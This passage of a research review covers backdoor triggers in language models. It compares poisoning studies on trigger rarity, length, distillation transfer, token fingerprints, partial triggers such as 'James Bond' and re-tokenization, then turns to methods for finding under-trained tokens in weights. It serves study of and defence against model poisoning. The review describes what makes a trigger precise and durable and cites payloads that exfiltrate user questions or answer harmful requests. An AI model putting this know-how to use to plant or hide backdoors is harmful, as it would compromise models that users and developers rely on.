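The correlations that Wang and colleagues report between frequency and false triggers are also negative (−0.25, −0.14 and −0.16), meaning that rarer words caused slightly more false triggers, yet they conclude that rare words lower the false trigger rate. Only the correlation for CodeT5 is statistically significant, and false triggers were very rare in all three models. The results for unseen symbols fit their conclusion better, since 16 of the 18 runs had no false triggers and the other two had one each.

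The theory roughly predicts a small effect here. The trigger is the whole line of code, and if no clean sample contains that line, the counting model's prediction is the same for all 96 words. Frequency would matter only to the extent that a model relied on the one word that changed. The range of word frequencies was also narrow, with the most common word only about ten times as frequent as the rarest. The study therefore cannot rule out a large effect for a word like "return", which appears in 77% of samples.

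Message length made a bigger difference. Wang and colleagues added up to ten words of similar frequency to the message. With five poisoned samples, the average success rate for CodeT5+ was 2.4% with one to five added words and 29.6% with six to ten. Triggers of nearly equal length did not differ significantly, and nearly all of these runs had no false triggers. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, length also seemed to matter more than rarity for false triggers. These results make the short TATA-box trigger a more serious problem for the frequency explanation.

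Batch size, the number of samples a model processes before each update, had an even stronger effect. With 10 poisoned samples in 10,000, the average success rate fell from over 80% at a batch size of 1 to under 5% at 32. In a small batch, fewer clean samples dilute each poisoned one. Estimates of how dangerous a trigger is may therefore differ between studies only because their batch sizes differ.

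### How much poison these experiments used

The DNA models needed far more poisoned data than the best-known result for text would suggest. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each setting. They found that 250 documents worked at every model size, making up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter models and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter ones. GENERator's training data for the TATA box contained about 27,000 poisoned samples, over 100 times as many, but the trigger still failed.

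The payloads differ greatly in difficulty. The models that Souly and colleagues trained only had to write gibberish, while a DNA model had to write the exact payload. Koilakos and colleagues also never changed the amount of clean data, so it is unclear whether their 0.35% threshold depends on the percentage of poisoned samples or on their number. Souly and colleagues did not vary how common the trigger's tokens were, so we can't infer from their figure of 250 documents how many an attacker would need for a common word.

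In the code models, the number of poisoned samples seems to matter more than the percentage, but only up to some training set size. With 20 poisoned samples, the printed-message trigger kept a success rate above 70% in CodeT5 and above 60% in CodeT5+ as the training set grew from 100,000 to 300,000 samples. On the full set of 454,451, the rates were 2% and 3%. PLBART did not learn any trigger from 20 samples at these sizes.

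*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compared a rare trigger, a string of unusual punctuation, with ordinary file paths that contain a company's name. With poison at 0.1% of the training data, the largest model produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% of prompts with the rare one. This appears to reverse the usual advantage of rare triggers, but the gap may have more to do with where the trigger appeared than with how common it was. The file path was part of the user's request, while the punctuation was in a block of background text attached to an unrelated task.

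### Common words in distillation

Common words do have a clear advantage in distillation, where developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. They asked whether a teacher's backdoor would transfer to the student when the distillation text was clean.

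They began with six backdoored versions of Llama 2 from earlier research. Each backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful requests, and most of the triggers were rare strings such as "BadMagic". Attack success rates ranged from 10% to 93% in the teachers but were no higher than 6% in the students. For three of the six students, the trigger made no difference or slightly lowered the rate of harmful answers. The trigger words occurred in about 1% of the distillation instructions or not at all.

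De Muri and colleagues then used triggers made of three words that were each common in the distillation data but rarely occurred together. When the payload was answering in French, the attack success rate was 92% for the teacher and 63% for the student, with a false trigger rate of 2%. When the payload was harmful requests, the attack success rate was 99% for the teacher and 24% for the student.

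They also tested the effect of frequency directly by keeping the trigger the same and changing how many distillation examples contained at least one of its words. The backdoor transferred better with more such examples. Most of the effect came from examples with only one of the trigger's three words, probably because these were by far the most numerous. When the researchers compared methods of choosing trigger words, more frequent words generally transferred better, but no method was best on every dataset.

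A student can have a high success rate without a working backdoor. A Qwen student answered 63% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. A Mistral student answered 21% either way. Distillation seems to have damaged both models' safety training in general. The French payload gives clearer evidence of a backdoor, since students rarely switched to French without the trigger.

These results are consistent with the theory that common words make poor triggers, because the trigger words were common only in the later distillation data. When De Muri and colleagues planted the backdoor in the teacher, they removed every clean example that contained a trigger word, so no clean example competed with the poison.

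Natural uses of a trigger word weaken the backdoor in ordinary training, but in distillation they train the student to copy the teacher's predictions after that word. If the teacher gives the payload a probability of 0.02 after a single trigger word, where a clean model would give it almost none, the student learns to do the same.

An auditor therefore can't rely only on a token's frequency in the original training data to find triggers. The teacher had seen the trigger words many times in pretraining, so a search for under-trained tokens would miss all of them. Fine-tuning still turned them into an effective trigger because the fine-tuning data contained no clean uses of them.

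### Fingerprints made of under-trained tokens

*UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses under-trained tokens as "fingerprints", which let developers check whether another model is a copy of theirs. The developer trains their model to give a secret response to a secret input, then tries that input on the suspect model. A fingerprint works like a backdoor with a harmless payload.

Cai and colleagues used Land and Bartolo's method to select the 2% of the vocabulary that looked least trained. The trigger was a random sequence of 11 to 15 of these tokens, and the payload was a sequence of five. They fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters on this single pair for 30 passes, which took 6 to 26 minutes per model. As a control, they repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. To measure false triggers, they gave each fingerprinted model 500 random token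 sequences of similar length.

| Model | Under-trained tokens: learned? | False trigger rate | Random tokens: learned? | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes | 5.6% | Yes | 92.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | Yes | 2.8% | No | – |
| AmberChat | Yes | 0% | Yes | 40% |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 0% | No | – |

All four models learned the fingerprint made of under-trained tokens. The random-token version failed in two models and was imprecise in the other two. The fingerprinted Llama 2 gave the secret response to nearly any random sequence. These results fit the idea that a model can learn a response to an under-trained token without changing how it treats other tokens.

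The evidence is thin, though. Each model learned only one pair, so its success rate could only be 0% or 100%, and a different random choice of tokens might have changed the outcome. A second control, which mixed Chinese and Japanese characters with arbitrary tokens, worked in all four models and had no false triggers in Vicuna. The training data also contained only the fingerprint, so we can't tell from this experiment how much under-trained tokens would help an attacker whose poisoned examples have to compete with clean text.

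Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned the fingerprinted models on four public datasets, including maths problems and up to 200,000 multilingual examples. The fingerprint in Llama 2 survived all four. They report that the fingerprints in Vicuna and AmberChat also survived, but they give no figures and do not mention Gemma. They attribute the survival to the trigger tokens being so rare in ordinary fine-tuning data that training has little chance to change the response. This is plausible, but they did not test whether fingerprints made of common tokens would have lasted as long.

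If the explanation is right, it also accounts for the failure of rare triggers in distillation. Fine-tuning a backdoored model on data that lacks the trigger does little to disturb the backdoor, but using the same data to train another model to imitate it also does little to transfer the backdoor.

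## Triggers of one token and of several tokens

The number of tokens in a trigger does not reliably predict how well it works. Some long triggers rarely activate by accident, but a model can respond to a single word from the trigger phrase. Precision seems to depend more on whether the training data includes similar strings without the payload. The evidence is piecemeal because experiments use different models, payloads and amounts of poison, and few test one-token and several-token triggers side by side.

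### Ease of learning

The earliest direct comparison, now mainly of historical interest, is *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021). The researchers planted backdoors in BERT, an older model used mostly for classifying text. As triggers, they chose nine English words that BERT's tokenizer splits into one to nine tokens, from "Instrumentalist" (one) to "Floccinaucinihilipilification" (nine). They fine-tuned the backdoored model to classify Amazon reviews or tweets, and counted how many copies of a trigger it took, on average, to change the model's answer.

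Every word needed between one and three copies. On the reviews, the best trigger had four tokens and the worst had five. On the tweets, the one-token and eight-token words tied for best, and the two-token word was worst. The correlation between the number of tokens and the number of copies was −0.05 for the reviews and −0.02 for the tweets, which is practically zero. For an attacker, the disadvantage of longer words is that they take up more of the text and are easier to notice.

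This result may not carry over to attacks with little poison. In related tests, Shen and colleagues used tens of thousands of poisoned samples, which gave BERT many chances to learn even a difficult trigger. A longer trigger can help when there are few poisoned samples. The code-summarizing models learned long messages more easily than short ones from five poisoned samples. The DNA models of Koilakos and colleagues failed to learn only one trigger, which had the fewest tokens and also ended in a very common token. By contrast, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* that when an attacker edits the weights directly, a long phrase can lower the attack success rate, while a common word makes the payload appear on ordinary prompts too.

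### False activation

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* compared nine triggers in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The payload was to send the user's question to a server the attacker controls. Each trigger was a phrase common in the datasets developers use late in training but rare in public text collections. The researchers trained a separate poisoned model for each trigger. As a baseline, they also trained a model on poisoned examples with no trigger, and it contacted the server on 32% of prompts.

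| Type of trigger | Examples | Payload rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-like | "Answer Choices: (A)"; "You are a SQL expert. Given the following database schema" | 0–18% |
| Medical | "mmHg, pulse"; "presents to the emergency department" | 28–29% |
| None (baseline) | – | 32% |

When the trigger was present, the models trained on instruction-like phrases produced the payload 94–95% of the time. For the medical phrases, a false trigger rate of 28% is close to the baseline rate, which the model reached when it had no trigger to learn. The models trained on medical phrases had therefore mostly failed to connect the payload with the phrase.

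The paper suggests that length matters more than rarity, but its examples fit this only loosely. "Answer Choices: (A)" has 19 characters and "presents to the emergency department" has 36, yet the shorter phrase was the more precise trigger. Another property the paper mentions may explain more. Instruction-like phrases appear at predictable places in formatted prompts and seldom elsewhere. A medical phrase usually sits inside a long case description, and a model could associate the payload with the whole description. The paper does not establish the cause. All the triggers it names consist of several tokens, so it compares short phrases with long ones and does not include a one-token trigger.

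The researchers measured these rates before the reinforcement learning in the paper's title, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. For that stage, they chose a long trigger that begins "Respond with only the single letter of the correct answer" and used so little poison that the trigger had almost no effect at first. Clean reinforcement learning then strengthened the backdoor, because the attacker's server returned correct answers and contacting it earned rewards. The trigger did not become much less precise. On new questions, Qwen's attack success rate rose to about 30% while its false trigger rate stayed at zero. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the two rates reached about 73% and 7%.

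Having a trigger also greatly reduced the number of poisoned examples needed. On Qwen, the backdoor needed 40 to 45 with a trigger and about 3,000 without one. The paper's tentative explanation is that a backdoor without a trigger has to overcome, on every prompt, the model's tendency to answer directly, while a triggered one has to do so on only a few.

Long triggers are not always precise. The random-token fingerprint that Cai and colleagues taught Llama 2 was 11 to 15 tokens long, yet nearly any random sequence set it off, probably because the training data contained no other examples. By contrast, *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a false trigger rate of 0.1% and an attack success rate of 96.6% for a six-token trigger in a small experimental model. The training data included pairs of inputs that were identical except for the trigger, and the trigger's tokens never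 appeared in the ordinary data. Length, rarity and the paired examples could therefore each have contributed.

### James Bond and its parts

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when only some of a trigger's tokens appear, using the two-token phrase "James Bond". The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The trigger appeared in 150 poisoned examples, about 3% of the training data, and was meant to make the models give a wrong label. The baseline was "Tom Jerry", a phrase not used in training. With that phrase in the text, the models still gave the wrong label about 20% of the time through ordinary mistakes.

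| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| "James" alone | 42.7% | 43.2% | 49.9% |
| "Bond" alone | 40.8% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| One token between the words | 74.3% | 78.2% | 90.6% |
| Two tokens between | 50.0% | 54.3% | 70.2% |
| Three tokens between | 45.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| Twenty tokens between | 43.7% | 47.0% | 50.1% |
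| "Tom Jerry" (baseline) | 19.9% | 18.8% | 20.1% |

Reversing the order to "Bond James" also lowered the success rate considerably. Variants such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" were less effective than the original phrase but still had a noticeable effect.

Because the models make ordinary mistakes too, these rates overstate how often the backdoor fires. If b is the baseline error rate and the backdoor fires with probability f, the observed rate is

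r = b + (1 − b)f, so f = (r − b) / (1 − b).

For Llama, this gives a firing probability of about 0.83 for the full phrase, 0.29 for "James" and 0.26 for "Bond". If the two words acted independently, at least one would trigger the backdoor with probability 1 − (0.71 × 0.74), or about 0.47, and the observed rate would be about 58%. It is actually 87% when the words are adjacent and 44% when they are 20 tokens apart. Llama therefore learned a strong response to the pair and a weaker response to each word, and two distant words work no better than one. The calculation is rough because it assumes that ordinary mistakes and the backdoor are independent and takes its baseline from a separate set of runs.

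Training on several similar triggers at once made the backdoor less exact. Adding phrases whose words have embeddings close to those of "James" and "Bond", such as "Jim Bar", raised the backdoor's success rate on Llama from 43% to 71% for "James" alone, and from 44% to 86% when 20 tokens separated the two words. Adding phrases with less similar words left both rates almost unchanged, so the extra poison does not explain the increases. The model more likely learned a general response to a family of similar words.

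Training with decoy phrases, as Khilar did, makes a model respond more exactly to its trigger. The James Bond experiments had no such decoys, so little in their training taught the models to treat "James" alone as harmless. A model may also respond to a longer trigger when one token is wrong, as the GENERator DNA model did with its four-token nullomer.

This tolerance may let an auditor notice a backdoor after finding only part of the trigger. Khilar describes a search of a model's weights that recovers "ledger" from the four-token trigger "Quartz ledger:", after which an auditor can test likely completions of the trigger.

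### A single token as a password

One-token triggers can't be split into smaller tokens that appear separately, but they can still have near variants. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested some of these variants in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, while looking for ways to stop a model from learning a bad habit along with a good one. They built on inoculation prompting, in which developers add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad habit, so that the model associates the habit with the instruction. The developers then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

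In one extension, the researchers added a condition that the instruction applied only when the password "dziew" was present. This string is a single ordinary token in every model they tested. Some training examples paired the same instruction with a wrong password and good behaviour. This training deliberately planted a trigger with two parts, the instruction and the password.

The experiment covered six combinations of model and habit, with three training runs for each, and the habit was scored from 0 to 100. With the instruction and the correct password, average scores ranged from 70 to 97. With a missing, wrong or altered password, the highest score was below 32 in five of the combinations and about 40 in the sixth. The altered passwords were "[dziew]", "DZIEW" and a version in full-width letters, which look like ordinary letters but are different characters. In most cases these had about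 the same effect as no password. The exception was "[dziew]" in a Mistral model trained to flatter users, where the result was very uncertain (95% confidence interval 21 to 68).

In a small pilot, the researchers also replaced "dziew" with one of the reserved tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. They used the 8-billion-parameter model, whose unwanted behavior was writing in a poetic style.

| Prompt | "dziew" (three training runs) | Reserved token (one training run) |
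|---|---|---|
| Instruction and correct password | 70.2 | 74.4 |
| Instruction, no password | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| Instruction and a wrong password | 10.9–15.7 | 9.3–13.4 |
| Instruction and the password in capitals | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Ordinary prompt and correct password | 29.9 | 20.0 |

The reserved token worked about as well as the ordinary one. It may be slightly more precise, because it had less effect without the instruction (last row), but the confidence intervals overlap. The pilot used one training seed, one model and 50 questions per condition, so differences of a few points mean little. Both triggers were a single token, so the pilot can't show whether one token is better than several.

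In the pilot, the researchers started from a copy of the model in which the reserved token had a nonzero input embedding. They kept that embedding fixed during training, so all the learning took place in other parts of the network. The theory suggests that a rare token makes a good trigger partly because training on clean text does not change its input row. The pilot matters for audits because it shows that the row evidently does not have to change for the token to become a trigger, as long as the rest of the network can recognize the vector.

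Two of the earlier experiments also located the backdoor outside the embeddings. When Shen and colleagues replaced their backdoored BERT's embedding table with a clean model's, poisoned text still produced almost exactly the same output. Sivapiromrat and colleagues took a Llama model poisoned with several similar triggers, reset chosen parts to their original weights and retrained those parts on clean data. Doing this to the embedding table lowered the average attack success rate only from 90.3% to 86.6%, although the table had changed more during poisoning than any other layer. Doing it to the MLP layers, which process each position after attention has brought in information from earlier positions, lowered the rate to 26.8%. An auditor who inspects only the embedding table could therefore miss a backdoor, even one with a single-token trigger.

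### When the same text becomes different tokens

A tokenizer normally turns the same text into the same tokens every time, but its vocabulary usually allows other ways to spell that text. The nine-entry vocabulary from the byte-pair encoding example can spell "once" in five ways: once, on·ce, on·c·e, o·n·ce and o·n·c·e. The tokenizer always produces the first, which researchers call the canonical tokenization. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

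A model may still receive an alternative tokenization. A program can send token IDs directly, or tokenize two parts of a prompt separately and join the results, which splits any word that crosses the boundary. A developer can also randomize the tokenization. All of these methods leave the characters unchanged, unlike adding a leading space or using a capital or full-width letter, which changes the text itself.

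*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models process such alternatives. It tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, once with the text split at random into smaller tokens and once with every character as a separate token. The table shows the average share of its normal performance that each model kept.

| Model | Random split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
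| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some losses were much larger than the averages. On one set of science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77% to 32% when the text was split into single characters. In general, smaller pieces reduced performance more. An unusual split helped in a few tasks. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right instead of the left. The text of the questions was the same in both cases, so tokenization alone can change a model's behaviour considerably.

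Models that had only been pretrained did much worse. They often responded to character-level text with strings of misspelled words, although they sometimes appeared to understand the question. Models gained the ability to answer normally during supervised fine-tuning, where they learn from examples of instructions and responses. This ability depended on a template that separates the instruction from the response. When Zheng and colleagues removed the template from the fine-tuning of a small Llama model, the share of correctly spelled words in its answers fell from 79% to 7%.

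The researchers' explanation is that models understand the unusual tokens but treat them as typing errors. Both the pretrained and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat an oddly split word correctly more than 90% of the time. When shown a real misspelling and an oddly split but correctly spelled word, and asked which was misspelled, both scored close to chance (48% and 56%). By this explanation, a pretrained model continues in the style of the supposed errors, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently whatever the instruction looks like.

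### Do triggers survive re-segmentation?

These results suggest that a model that recognizes a planted trigger as a word might still respond when the word is split into unusual tokens, just as it can still repeat the word. But if the model recognizes particular token IDs, the split should disable the backdoor. This seems more likely when the trigger is an under-trained token, such as an obscure username, because the model may have seen that string only as a single token and never learned how it is spelled.

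None of the experiments described here directly tests whether a trigger depends on its exact tokens. A direct test would plant a trigger, feed the model the same characters split into different tokens, and measure the attack success rate. The closest experiment tried the password "[dziew]", which has the same five letters as the original but adds brackets. Replacing the space before a word with a bracket often changes how a tokenizer splits the word. The bracketed password mostly failed, which is consistent with a dependence on exact tokens. However, the brackets also changed the visible text, and the models had been trained to reject other passwords.

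Dependence on exact tokens is built into some newer architectures. Fogel and colleagues attacked a model that uses short sequences of token IDs to look up entries in a large memory table, and their backdoor acts through those entries. When they replaced the retrieved values with clean ones, the attack success rate fell from 96.6% to at most 0.32%. Splitting the trigger into different tokens would retrieve different entries, so it would probably lower the success rate similarly.

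*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested re-segmentation as a defence against a related problem, adversarial suffixes, which are strings designed to make a finished model misbehave. It used BPE-dropout, which skips a random share of merges and so breaks the text into more tokens. Success against suffixes does not guarantee success against backdoor triggers, because an attacker searches for a suffix without changing the model, whereas training teaches a model to respond to a trigger. *MBTSAD* (2025) proposes a defence against backdoors that combines token splitting with attention distillation, a form of retraining. Isolating the effect of splitting would require measuring it without the retraining.

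Anyone who already has a backdoored model could easily test directly whether random re-segmentation disables most triggers. If it does, a developer could apply it to incoming prompts without knowing what the trigger is. This would reduce quality somewhat. The loss from random splits ranged from about 7% in Qwen to 27% in OLMo.

### The findings compared

| Measure | One-token triggers | Several-token triggers | Conflicts and gaps |
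|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Models learned both an ordinary and a reserved token as passwords | In BERT, words of two to nine tokens worked about as well as a one-token word | Longer triggers were easier to learn in code models, but a long phrase did worse in a weight-editing attack |
| False activation | Wrong passwords had little effect; a common word as a trigger made the payload appear on ordinary prompts | 0–18% for instruction-like phrases, 28–29% for medical ones (baseline 32%) | One precise phrase was shorter than one of the imprecise ones, and a sequence of 11 to 15 random tokens was very imprecise |
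| Fragments and near variants | Capitals and full-width letters mostly disabled the password | One word of "James Bond" gave 41–50%, against about 20% for an unrelated phrase | Decoys in the training data made triggers more exact, and several similar triggers made them less so |
| Exact tokenization | Brackets around the password disabled it in most models, but they also changed the text | A backdoor in a memory table depends on the exact sequence of tokens | Chat models read unusual tokenizations fairly well, but whether planted triggers survive them is untested in these experiments |

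## Finding under-trained entries in a model's weights

Anyone with access to a model's weights can find most of its severely under-trained tokens with little compute and without seeing the training data. The usual method, which Land and Bartolo published in 2024, is to pick out suspicious rows in the embedding tables and then prompt the model to repeat the corresponding tokens. It worked very well on the one model for which they had full training counts. In some newer models, however, the length of a row is a poor indicator of how much training it received. Nor can anyone determine from the embedding tables alone whether a token is under-trained by accident or because of an attack.

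### Sorting the vocabulary

Land and Bartolo first use only the tokenizer to look for unreachable entries, converting each token to text and back. This test can't handle partial UTF-8 entries, because part of a character has no text of its own. Land and Bartolo list those entries separately, along with control tokens, which they recognize by their angle or square brackets.

The search then excludes partial UTF-8 and unreachable entries, because they don't fit into the automatic prompts in the last step. These entries can still reveal mistakes. In Cohere's Command R models, over 1,400 emoji that the developers had added by hand were unreachable, and their embeddings showed that they were also untrained.

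Unreachable entries can still have been trained. Many of the unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks in OLMo's tokenizer appeared in its training data, which Land and Bartolo trace partly to a change in the software library that runs the tokenizer. The test checks how the tokenizer works today, which may not be how it worked when the developers prepared the training data.

A configuration error can also hide unreachable entries. StableLM 2 inherited many tokens for multi-digit numbers, but its developers split numbers into single digits, so those tokens should have been unreachable. They initially passed the reachability test because of a bug, and the problem was visible only in the weights.

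### Short input rows

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained they look. If a model has separate input and output tables, Land and Bartolo use the length (or norm) of the token's input row e:

‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²),

where d is the number of values in the row. The shortest rows are the best candidates, because an unused token's row stays near its usually small starting length or shrinks under weight decay.

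The measure depends on how the developers applied weight decay. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affected only the rows in use at each step, so untrained rows did not shrink to zero, but they were still short enough to stand out. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output table instead.

### Output rows that point the same way

When a model has tied embeddings, length is less informative, but the rows of unused tokens still point in nearly the same direction. Land and Bartolo start from a set of n tokens that they know to be unused and average their output rows:

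u = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

They then compute the cosine distance between u and the row e of every other token:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For example, suppose rows have only two values and two unused tokens have the rows (5, 3) and (3, 3). Their average is u = (4, 3), which has length 5.

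| Token | Output row | Cosine distance from u | Straight-line distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 6) | 1 − 50/(10 × 5) = 0 | 5 |
| B | (3, 4) | 1 − 24/(5 × 5) = 0.04 | 1.4 |
| C | (−3, 4) | 1 − 0/(5 × 5) = 1 | 7.1 |

A and B are strong candidates, and C looks trained. Cosine distance ignores length, so A comes first even though its row is twice as long as u. Straight-line distance would put B first. In practice, the choice of measure seems to matter little. Land and Bartolo tried five measures on OLMo and confirmed between 175 and 179 tokens with each. They also tried removing the component that all rows share, which is large in Google's Gemma models, but this didn't consistently improve the results.

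The cosine test needs reference tokens. Candidates include reserved entries with names like "unused", byte values that valid UTF-8 never contains, and padding rows, which developers add at the end of the table to round up its size. Developers training a new model can also create reference tokens on purpose. *From Where Words Come* (2026) describes a series of 100-million-parameter models, each with three tokens that never appear in the training text, included to allow this analysis after training.

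### Asking the model to repeat a token

A ranking has no natural cutoff, so the last step tests the top 2% of candidates on the model. Land and Bartolo use three repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token easy to predict. One shows a device that has echoed the same input many times, one asks what the token means, and one repeats the token over and over. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

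To check the 2% cutoff, the same test was repeated on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo 1.7, a 7-billion-parameter model, and it confirmed 191. Testing only the 993 most suspicious tokens, the top 2%, confirmed 175, about 92% as many with a fiftieth of the tests. The confirmation rate was 17.6% among these candidates and, if the 175 are all among the 191, only 0.03% among the other tokens.

OLMo's developers also supplied counts of how often each token appeared in the first pass through the training data. All the embedding measures correlated strongly with these counts, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. This is the best evidence that the method detects a lack of training, but it comes from a single model.

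The prompts test only whether a model can write a token, so they can wrongly flag one that it has learned to read. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a control token that marks the start of a text. The weights show that this token occurred in training, but the model gives it a probability of about one in 100 million because it has only had to read the token. A token can also pass these very repetitive prompts and still cause trouble in a normal conversation, which is one reason to run broader behavioural tests.

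Across the models they surveyed, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 5–50% of the candidates, or 0.1–1% of the whole vocabulary. Some models fell well outside this range. Jamba had six confirmed tokens, about 0.01% of its vocabulary, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 had 2,450, or 1.6%. The method can confirm at most 2% of a vocabulary, and it confirmed 83% of Qwen's candidates, so Qwen probably has many more under-trained tokens just below the cutoff.

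### One tokenizer, different training data

Several groups of developers reused an existing tokenizer, which makes the survey a kind of natural experiment. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but comparing them is still useful because their vocabularies are nearly identical.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed / tested | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 | Same collection as the tokenizer |
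| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 / 993 | Same collection as the tokenizer |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo 1.7 7B | 178 / 993 | Different |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 / 999 | OpenAI's own |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 | OpenAI's own |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 / 999 | Different |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 / 999 | Different |

(The paper gives 178 for OLMo in its survey and 175 in the validation test, a difference too small to matter here.)

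Pythia's low count of under-trained tokens makes it unlikely that the 18-fold gap between GPT-NeoX and OLMo is due to chance. This strengthens the case that the gap comes from a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Many of OLMo's extra under-trained tokens are strings of punctuation, which suggests that its training data contained less of the unusual formatting the tokenizer had learned from.

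The fourfold difference between GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J is weaker evidence. Land and Bartolo had to choose candidates with different measures because GPT-2 has tied embeddings and GPT-J does not. Differences of this size also occur within a single family. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, while Command R had 306 and the larger Command R+ had 75. Something besides the choice of text, such as the size of the model or the length of its training, must affect the count.

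Developers often add entries to a vocabulary they inherit. Qwen and Llama 3 both started from the GPT-4 tokenizer, which has about 100,000 entries, and added tens of thousands more. Qwen's additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal text. The GPT-4 tokenizer's rules also let a token begin with a punctuation mark, which produced entries such as "$PostalCodesNL". The tokenizer splits the same string differently after a space, so such an entry is used even less often than the string appears.

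One repetitive file can be enough to create a vocabulary entry. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, published the text used to build its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace some bad entries to their sources. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeats "Lorem ipsum" text to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others came from one file of solutions to a word game, sorted by Swiss German dialect.

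Matching the data does not remove the problem entirely, because the way a vocabulary is built also matters. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers built from the same text for small Llama models. The tokenizers share the first 90% of their entries, but the last 10% are ordinary word pieces in one and entries that can span several words in the other. The tokenizer with multi-word entries had far fewer suspicious entries, as measured by cosine distance from a few unused dummy tokens.

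### When row length misleads

Two studies from 2026 test the length measure on current models. The first, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), estimated how often each of the 256 tokens that stand for a single byte appeared in the training data of four open models. It did this first by tokenizing 540 megabytes of public text and then from the lengths of the embedding rows.

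Row length almost perfectly identified tokens that never occur. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 padding rows that no input can select, with a typical length of 0.23, while its ordinary tokens have a typical length of 0.93. Valid UTF-8 never contains 13 of the 256 byte values. In all four models, the rows for exactly those 13 were far too short compared with those for other bytes outside the basic English character set. Three rare but valid byte values never appeared in the 540-megabyte text sample, but their rows had clearly been trained, so the weights were even more sensitive than the sample.

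Row length was much less reliable for estimating how often a token had occurred. In Qwen3.8-27B, rows became longer as tokens became more common, up to a frequency of about one in 6,000, and then slightly shorter. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same vocabulary, the turning point came at about one in 180,000. Above the turning point, a common token can have the same row length as a much rarer one. For Qwen3.5-9B and another small model, MiniCPM5-2B, the length-based frequency estimate for the typical valid byte was 50 to 60 times lower than its frequency in the text sample.

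The second study, *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026), found that row length follows token frequency weakly or not at all in some models. Its main aim was to explain a distortion in a geometric measurement. The rank correlation between row length and token count was 0.50 for Kimi K3 and 0.39 for Qwen3.8-27B, but only 0.15 for GLM-4.7. It was close to zero for Gemma-4, whose rows all have the same length by design.

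For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the correlation was −0.29, because the shortest rows belonged to frequent tokens. This model has separate input and output tables, so the standard method would rank its tokens by row length and probably fill the candidate list with ordinary words. Testing with prompts would rule out those words, but they would already have displaced tokens that deserved testing. The cosine measure might do better. The correlations are rough, since Quemy counted tokens in Wikipedia articles that contain less than half of each of these vocabularies.

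Even where short rows belong to rarer tokens, those tokens may have had plenty of training. Quemy compared two small Pythia models with copies saved before training. The shortest tenth of the models' rows had changed direction as much as the others. Only the most extreme rows, such as padding, had clearly never been trained.

### GlitchHunter

The original discovery of glitch tokens came from clustering embeddings, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, turned that idea into a search tool called GlitchHunter. It uses the embeddings to decide which tokens to test, and works as follows:

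1. Link each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding table. A link has the weight exp(−max(0, d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance between the two tokens, ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and σ adjusts for how crowded the area is. Close neighbours therefore have strong links.
2. Divide the resulting network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups whose members are closely linked.
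3. Test a random 5% of the tokens in each cluster on the model, and keep the whole cluster if any of them fail.
4. Repeat the process with the remaining tokens until no more clusters drop out, and report whatever is left.

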